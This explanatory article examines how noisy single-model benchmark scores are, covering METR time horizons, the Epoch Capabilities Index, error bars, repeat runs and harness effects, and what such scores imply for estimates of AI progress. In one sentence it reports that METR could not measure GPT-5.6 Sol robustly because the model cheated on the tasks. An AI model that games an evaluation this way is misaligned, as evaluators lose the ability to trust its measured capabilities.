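# Noise in single-model benchmark results and what it means for estimates of AI progress

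## What does one model's score say about the pace of AI progress?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish scores when they release a model, and independent groups run their own tests. A single score measures one model's performance on one test. It is not enough to establish how fast AI as a whole is improving, though readers often use it that way.

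The usual way to measure the pace of AI progress is to plot many models' scores against their release dates. Most such plots focus on frontier models, those among the most capable when they were released. The trend is the line or curve that relates these models' capability to their release dates, and its slope is the pace of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. The second-longest lead since then lasted a little over three months.

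A single benchmark makes a poor vertical axis for such a plot because it separates models only in the middle of its range. Models that are too weak for the test all score zero, or about 25% by guessing if every question offers four answers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable. Scores similarly bunch together near 100%, and models now pass through the range in between quickly, sometimes within months. Most current discussion of trends relies on two measures that avoid this problem.

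### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do. Most of them work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a slow piece of trading software run thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

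A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a measured horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

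Horizons span an enormous range. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, a ratio of 3,300. On an ordinary axis every early model would lie flat against zero. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that going from one minute to two takes up as much room as going from one hour to two, and growth by a constant percentage becomes a straight line:

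$$\log_2 h(t) = a + b\,t$$

Here *h* is the frontier time horizon, *t* is the release date, and the slope *b* is the number of doublings per unit of time. The doubling time is therefore 1/*b*.

In the table that METR (2026) published in January, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes. The ratio is 5.33, or 2.42 doublings. Anthropic released the two models 273 days apart, on 24 February and 24 November 2025, which gives a doubling time of 273/2.42, or about 113 days. This figure uses only two points, each with a wide margin of error, so it is not a reliable estimate of the pace of progress. It is also sensitive to changes in either horizon. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's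 stayed the same, the doubling time would be about 130 days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one suite of tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, and Epoch AI estimates it from 41 benchmarks together. The idea resembles chess ratings. A player has a rating, a chess puzzle can have one on the same scale, and the gap between the two predicts whether the player will solve the puzzle. In the ECI each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score depends on the difference:

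$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α measures how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty.

The size of a jump in raw scores is a bad guide to the size of an advance, because scores rise more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. The same gain in capability, from 140 to 150 on the index, should raise a model's score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

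Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of models' benchmark scores, since none of them can be observed directly. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that shared a test with each. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch warns that an ECI value is not meaningful on its own, but that differences between models and relative changes in the slope of the trend are. Because Epoch fits everything jointly, a model's value can also change when data on other models arrive, even if the model itself takes no new test.

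The ECI and METR's time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, found that a linear fit on estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the ECI, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

### What goes into one score

Take a model's score on either scale, the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. It is useful to think of it as a sum:

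*observed score = trend at the release date + the model's own departure from the trend + effects of test conditions and of training toward the test + chance error of measurement*

Only the trend term bears on the pace of progress. A single score gives the total and leaves the split unknown.

A model's own departure from the trend is a real property of that model, so repeated testing would not remove it. The developer may have had an unusually good idea, spent more on training, or focused on programming and neglected images. Epoch AI publishes a trend line for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with data up to 1 September 2026. On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, the line stood at an ECI of 150.1, and GPT-5 lies almost exactly on it. By the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the line had reached about 154.3, more than four points above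 that model's ECI of 150.0.

In METR's January table, by contrast, Opus 4.5 has the longest horizon, 320 minutes against 214 for GPT-5, although the two models are level on the ECI. Chance may explain part of that gap, but it probably doesn't explain all such gaps. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with the ones their formula predicted. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Whether a model appears ahead of the trend or behind it can therefore depend on the benchmark.

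Test conditions include the wording of the prompt, the software that gives the model its tools, and the amount of computation the tester allows. A developer can also tune a model for a well-known benchmark, which can raise its score there more than it improves the model's ability on new tasks of the same kind. Epoch acknowledges that the ECI may overestimate some models for this reason.

Random measurement error has two sources. A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The test also includes only a sample of the possible tasks (228 in METR's January suite), so some models happen to get tasks that suit them.

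Some of these errors are noise and some are bias. Noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it averages out over repeated measurements. If the errors are independent, taking four times as many measurements halves the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Bias shifts scores in the same direction every time, so repetition makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. For example, if a model is given a badly designed set of tools, the average of a hundred runs will underestimate its ability just as a single run would.

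How much repetition reduces noise depends on what is repeated. More runs on the same tasks average out the luck of single attempts, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. More tasks reduce both, but do not change how far the model itself lies from the trend. More models average out these departures, provided the sample does not favour models above the trend. The effects of test conditions and training partly cancel across models if one developer's choices raise scores and another's lower them, but they do not cancel at all if every developer trains harder toward the same popular tests.

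An error that all models share shifts the whole trend line up or down but doesn't change its slope. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks taking people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for models, so a suite with easier ones lengthens every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope of their trend more than any particular model's horizon. In a later METR note, one of the paper's main authors added that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

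Biases that grow along the trend line are worse, because they change its slope. The mistake that METR corrected in March tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than the same data warranted. Another bias of this kind may remain, because METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the others. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too long, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

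Epoch draws a range around its trend line that shows how much all this can matter for one model. The range allows for uncertainty in the scores and in the line, and for the scatter of models around the line. For a new frontier model on 9 June 2026, the 90% range ran from 158.9 to 166.9. The line rises about 14 points a year, so those eight points amount to nearly seven months of progress.

### A jump in level and a change in slope

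Even if a new model is truly more capable than the trend predicted, and its score reflects neither measurement error nor training toward the test, the pace of progress may not have changed. Acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope of the trend, not a one-time jump in its level.

On a hypothetical index, the best new release each quarter scores three points more than the previous quarter's best. In July, a new model scores 160, compared with a trend value of 156. The table gives four possible histories, with invented numbers.

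| | January | April | July | October | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 150 | 153 | 156 | 159 | 162 |
| One exceptional model | 150 | 153 | 160 | 159 | 162 |
| Lasting jump in level | 150 | 153 | 160 | 163 | 166 |
| Acceleration | 150 | 153 | 160 | 167 | 174 |

After a lasting jump in level, models stay four points above the old trend line but still gain three points a quarter. Under acceleration, they gain seven points a quarter. Analysts express the difference as a slope ratio, which is the slope after a chosen or estimated date (the breakpoint) divided by the slope before it. With the breakpoint in April, acceleration gives a ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. For a jump in level, the slope from July onward equals the slope up to April, so the ratio is 1. When progress is measured in time horizons, a jump in level multiplies all later horizons by a constant but doesn't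 change the doubling time, whereas acceleration shortens it.

The exceptional model, the jump in level and the acceleration all produce a score of 160 in July, so improving the July test cannot distinguish between them. The October release provides the first score that can, but that score also includes the new model's own departure from the trend and measurement error.

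## How much would a model's score change if the test were repeated?

Asking the same model the same questions again shows how much its answers vary. Testing it on new questions of the same kind shows how much the score depended on the original questions. A developer can also retrain the model from a different random starting point, which produces a slightly different model. A published error bar may cover one or more of these sources of variation, and many published scores have no error bar.

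### Error bars on a question-and-answer test

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. What we want to know is the score the model would get on the whole population, and the published score is an estimate of it. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of that estimate is

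$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that solves half of a 43-problem test has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43), or 7.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 35% to 65%. A model that gets 90% on a 198-question test has a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from about 86% to 94%. The second estimate is tighter because the test is longer and because *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the score, shrinks as *p* approaches 100%.

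This formula lumps together two kinds of luck. Miller separates them by writing the score on question *i* as *x* + *ε*, where *x* is the model's average score on that question over many attempts and *ε* is the luck of one attempt. If the model answers each question *K* times and the tester averages the results, the squared standard error is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n}$$

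Var(*x*) measures how much the model's success rate differs from question to question. The other term is the average variance of single attempts divided by *K*, so more attempts can shrink only this term.

In Miller's example, the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and the average variance of an attempt is 1/6. Two-thirds of the total variance therefore comes from chance in single attempts. For the 43-problem test, the standard error falls from 7.6 points with one attempt per problem to 6.2 with two, 5.4 with four and 4.8 with ten. It never falls below 4.4, because repeating the test doesn't reduce the error from the choice of the 43 problems. If a model always passes or always fails each problem, repeating the test doesn't reduce the standard error.

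Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next piece of text. Take a true/false test on which the model's success rates are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong a question it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the randomness of single attempts, but it triples Var(*x*) from 1/12 to 1/4, and no number of repeats can reduce that. Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. In another of Miller's examples, the average rises from 67% to 75% although the model is the same.

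The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, and in many tests they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once, so the tenth question on that passage adds much less information than the first. The remedy is to add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

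$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} d_g^{\,2}}, \qquad d_g = \sum_{i \in g} (s_i - \bar s)$$

Here *s* is the score on a question, *s̄* is the average score, and *d* is the total deviation of the questions in one group *g*. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Miller found that accounting for these groups raised the standard error for Anthropic models from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as a thousand independent ones.

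### Comparing two models on the same questions

Readers usually want to know whether one model is better than another. If the two models took separate tests, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of the two squared standard errors. If they took the same test, part of the error cancels, because a batch of unusually hard questions lowers both scores:

$$SE_{A-B}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B$$

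The correlation *ρ* measures how much the two models agree on which questions are hard. Suppose one model gets 90% and another 87% on the same 198 questions. If we ignore that both models answered the same questions, the three-point gap has a standard error of 3.2 points. With a correlation of 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, the standard error falls to 2.3 points. This reduction requires no extra testing, but chance could still easily produce a three-point gap.

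Miller also calculates how large a difference must be before a test is likely to detect it. Detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, takes about 970 independent questions, even if neither model's answers to a given question vary between attempts. With 198 questions and one attempt at each, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 13 points. Ten attempts at each question reduce that to about 7.5 points. These numbers depend on assumed variances and correlations, but they give a fair idea of how little a short test can show about two similar models.

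### What happens when people do repeat the test

In most newer benchmarks, a model acts as an agent, taking many steps such as running programs or clicking through websites before anyone marks the result. A small difference early on can change the rest of the attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two sets of supporting software. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

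If two equally good agents each take the test once, and each has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. They would differ by more than two points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions against applying their range to other tests, because the spread depends on the tasks, models and conditions, and says testers need to measure it for their own setup. Reporting the best of several runs adds an upward bias to the noisy scores.

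The web-programming benchmark *WatchPoint* (2026) includes an accidental test of repeatability. In one arrangement, a simulated user gave the model feedback, but only after its first attempt had failed, so the first attempts with and without the simulated user were repeats of each other, at temperature zero. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) switched. Most of these changes cancel in the total. If 113 tasks flip independently, with either direction equally likely, the overall score typically moves by only about one percentage point. Scores for single projects, which have about 20 tasks each, moved much more, and in the worst case one fell from 60% to 25%. Tasks in the same project can also fail together, which makes the total less stable than it would be if they flipped independently.

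Scores on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where models operate business software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across runs, although the testers reset the software to an identical state each time. On another task, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score of 0.80, but the Qwen model couldn't reproduce it. Both cases were picked to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how much scores vary on average.

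Repeating the training is much more expensive, and few people do it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained an existing model to reason in Greek three times, with the same data and settings but a different random seed each time. The seed sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the training examples. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured before, and larger than the ±3.4-point error from the choice of 1,000 test items.

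The standard deviation of 4.4 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs, two of which nearly agree. Much of the drop came from logic questions, and the weak version also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. The experiment covered a light adaptation of a small model at one company, and it is unclear whether full training runs of frontier models vary as much. If they do, the variation is part of the finished model's own departure from the trend, and further testing of that model would not reveal it.

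### How METR puts an interval around a time horizon

A time horizon is a point on a fitted curve rather than an average, so it needs a different error calculation. The suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, according to a note on the method that METR published in March 2026 (its tracker page gives six), and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits this curve separately for every model:

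$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

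The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6.

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by resampling the existing data. METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then samples tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks the same way, refits the curve, and repeats the process. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows how much the horizon might change with different tasks of the same kind and new attempts. The bootstrap takes the human times and the shape of the curve as given.

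METR came close to repeating a test in January 2026, when it moved its tests to new software and ran some models on the same tasks under both systems. On the enlarged suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes on the old system and 57 on the new one, and o3's was 116 and 119. The changes were larger on the older, smaller suite, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164 and GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0. The software caused some of this change, since METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system. Even with that effect, no model's horizon changed by much more than a third.

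The published intervals are far wider than the differences between repeated estimates. METR's two estimates for Opus 4.5 on the old suite were 289 and 270 minutes, while the interval ran from 104 minutes to over 21 hours. METR points out that its bootstrap overstates the variation between runs because it also covers the choice of tasks. When METR changed the tasks as well as the software, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

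More attempts at each task would reduce the error only slightly. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rates on the mixed third were spread evenly between 0 and 1, luck would account for about 22% of the variance in its score with one attempt per task, and about 3% with eight. The rest would come from which tasks are in the suite.

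### Why the newest models are the hardest to measure

Tasks that a model passes some of the time, and harder ones that it fails, help most in estimating its horizon. Frontier models have few of either. METR's suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Most of these 31 lengths are estimated rather than measured. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report by the news site The Decoder.

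The intervals in the table show this effect. The first four come from METR's January figures. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert gives the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. The last column shows the width of each interval in doublings, which is how many times the lower end must double to reach the upper end.

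| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 1.7 |
| o3 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | 3.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | 2.7 |

METR calls all values above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so the narrower interval for Mythos Preview doesn't mean its measurement is better. The upper ends of both intervals, 55 hours for Mythos Preview and 66 hours for Opus 4.6, are well beyond the suite's longest task. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote about Opus 4.6 in a comment that Lee quotes.

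No task constrains the curve at the long end, so its slope at the short end has a surprising influence on the horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed record was strictly better. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, where a steep curve would predict almost certain success. Those few failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

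The regularization error that METR corrected in March worked through the same mechanism. Regularization is a penalty that keeps a fit from taking extreme values, and METR's version penalised steep slopes. Flattening the curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks for a strong model, which passes most of the suite, and to shorter tasks for a weak model, which fails most of it.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval dropped from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But models have since become too capable for that suite to measure well, too. In June 2026, METR also could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated.

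METR's next update came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week falls within the earlier intervals for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the original suite could not have ruled out that Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February.

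### One model, several defensible horizons

In its March note, METR tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depends on choices that another careful analyst might have made differently. It used Opus 4.6 because that model had the longest horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to those choices.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
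| Same slope *β* for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Changing only the shape of the curve changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with a small failure rate for easy tasks, curves with thicker tails, and plain rolling averages. It compared them by leaving out one task family at a time and checking how well each curve predicted the results on the missing tasks. The version with a common slope for all models predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon about 30% shorter than the standard curve does. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than it removes.

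All these curves assume that difficulty for a model rises with human time in some regular way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks, while outside this range difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A little luck can also greatly change a model's estimated horizon within the two-to-30-minute range. Current frontier models are far past that range, but some older models on METR's chart are not.

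The result on private tasks shows most clearly how much a few tasks can matter. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that cut comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and Opus 4.6 had 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 appears to be especially good at optimisation tasks, and several of the public tasks are of this kind. In Miller's terms, this variation comes from the choice of questions, so more attempts at each task would not reduce it.

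Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most long tasks have no human times. Capping all tasks at eight hours, to limit overestimates among the longest ones, lowers recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

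METR also tried SIMEX, a method that adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon lengthens, and extends the relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This gives the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table. The method is unreliable here, since adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR can't rule out a true reduction in the horizon anywhere between 0 and 60%.

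Most of METR's variations shorten the horizon, but one correction to the human times lengthens it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out when it averages completion times. Including them raises the tasks' estimated difficulty and lengthens models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

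Witkin makes a similar point in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. If he is right, the error bars are too narrow for claims about people in general. But this kind of error would shift all the models together, and ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### The dispute over METR's intervals

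Critics of the time horizon say that its intervals are too wide to separate models that anyone can tell apart. Users had no doubt that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was better than GPT-4, released in March 2023, yet their intervals overlap substantially. So do those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 in the table above, although one horizon is twice the other. On this view, METR's chart can show progress over several years but not over the few months that people now use it to measure.

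METR staff accept that the intervals are wide, but say that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which all the models share, so the differences between models are generally significant even where the intervals overlap. Miller makes the same argument for paired comparison. METR fits and resamples each model separately, so its published intervals don't show how strongly two models' errors are correlated.

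Whether o3 is clearly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet depends on how correlated the errors in their horizon estimates are. o3's estimated horizon is 1.01 doublings longer, and the published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.44 doublings for Claude and 0.37 for o3. If the errors are independent, o3's horizon is between 0.9 and 4.4 times as long as Claude's, with 95% confidence, so the two could be equal. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the range is 1.2 to 3.5 and o3 is clearly ahead. METR could settle the question by repeatedly resampling the tasks, using the same sample for both models, refitting both curves, and recording the ratio of the horizons each time.

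METR's reply is right in principle, but models share only part of the error. When METR changed its suite in January, Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 2.1 to 1.5 times GPT-5's, because the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Some of that difference may be due to chance in the new runs, but changing the tasks evidently doesn't affect all models' horizons equally.

The reply is weakest at the frontier, where people most want to use it. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. The public tasks favoured Opus 4.6 in particular, so comparing the two models on the same tasks does not remove that advantage. Other models' horizons typically changed by no more than 10% without those tasks. If the same is true of GPT-5.2's horizon of about six hours, Opus 4.6's lead shrinks from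 a factor of two to between 1.1 and 1.3.

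## How much does a score depend on how the model was tested?

Two careful testers can get different scores from the same model on the same questions because they set up the test differently. A tester has to write instructions for the model, connect it to tools, decide how long it may work and how many tries it gets, and define what counts as a pass. These choices make up elicitation, everything a tester does at test time to get a model's best performance.

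### Harness, tools and prompts

The harness, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context (the text it can see at any moment) and passes it the tasks, can have a very large effect on the model's score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026.

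ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests every model with a minimal Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds features the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features carry over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
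|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores come from different effort settings, but effort explains almost none of the gap between them. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. This suggests that Astra had to redo much of its reasoning when it had only its notes.

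METR found nothing comparable when it tried other harnesses on its own tasks. It normally uses two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and the harness carries out only the top-rated action. Sceptics thought Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for programming with their own models, would do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe.

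Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples, about what chance would produce. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so the estimate favours Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant. METR also tested whether a larger token budget would help Claude Code, but raising it from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

Claude Code and Codex are mostly for work in which a person checks in from time to time, but nobody checks in during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. The four harnesses also differ mainly in how they plan and prompt, while ARC Prize's two differ in what the model can remember. This may be why only the ARC-AGI-3 scores changed so much. But METR's intervals are so wide that the test could easily have missed a 20% or 30% increase in horizons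 from a different harness.

Tools can change what a test measures. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a maze solver and then added programs to handle combat and patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

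The wording of prompts and the handling of answers also affect scores, though their effects have been measured less often. METR thinks that telling agents in Claude Code and Codex not to give up early might improve their results moderately. It also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. A tester who doesn't read the failed runs would mistake such scoring errors for a lack of ability.

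### Reasoning effort

Many models now have a setting for how much they reason, usually from "none" or "low" to "max". *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. Turning reasoning on often made the biggest difference. On AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 7.3% with no reasoning to 89.7% at low effort. The highest setting tested added only another 7.3 points.

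*ReasonLab* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, while increasing the reasoning budget eightfold added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. At the medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of their budget, so a larger budget could add little.

Models can also score lower at higher effort settings. On Terminal-Bench, where models carry out tasks on a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. With one run per task, chance could easily produce that difference. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 79.7% with reasoning off and 72.3% at low effort over ten attempts per problem. Chance is a less likely explanation here, but with only 30 problems, the gap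 is still uncertain.

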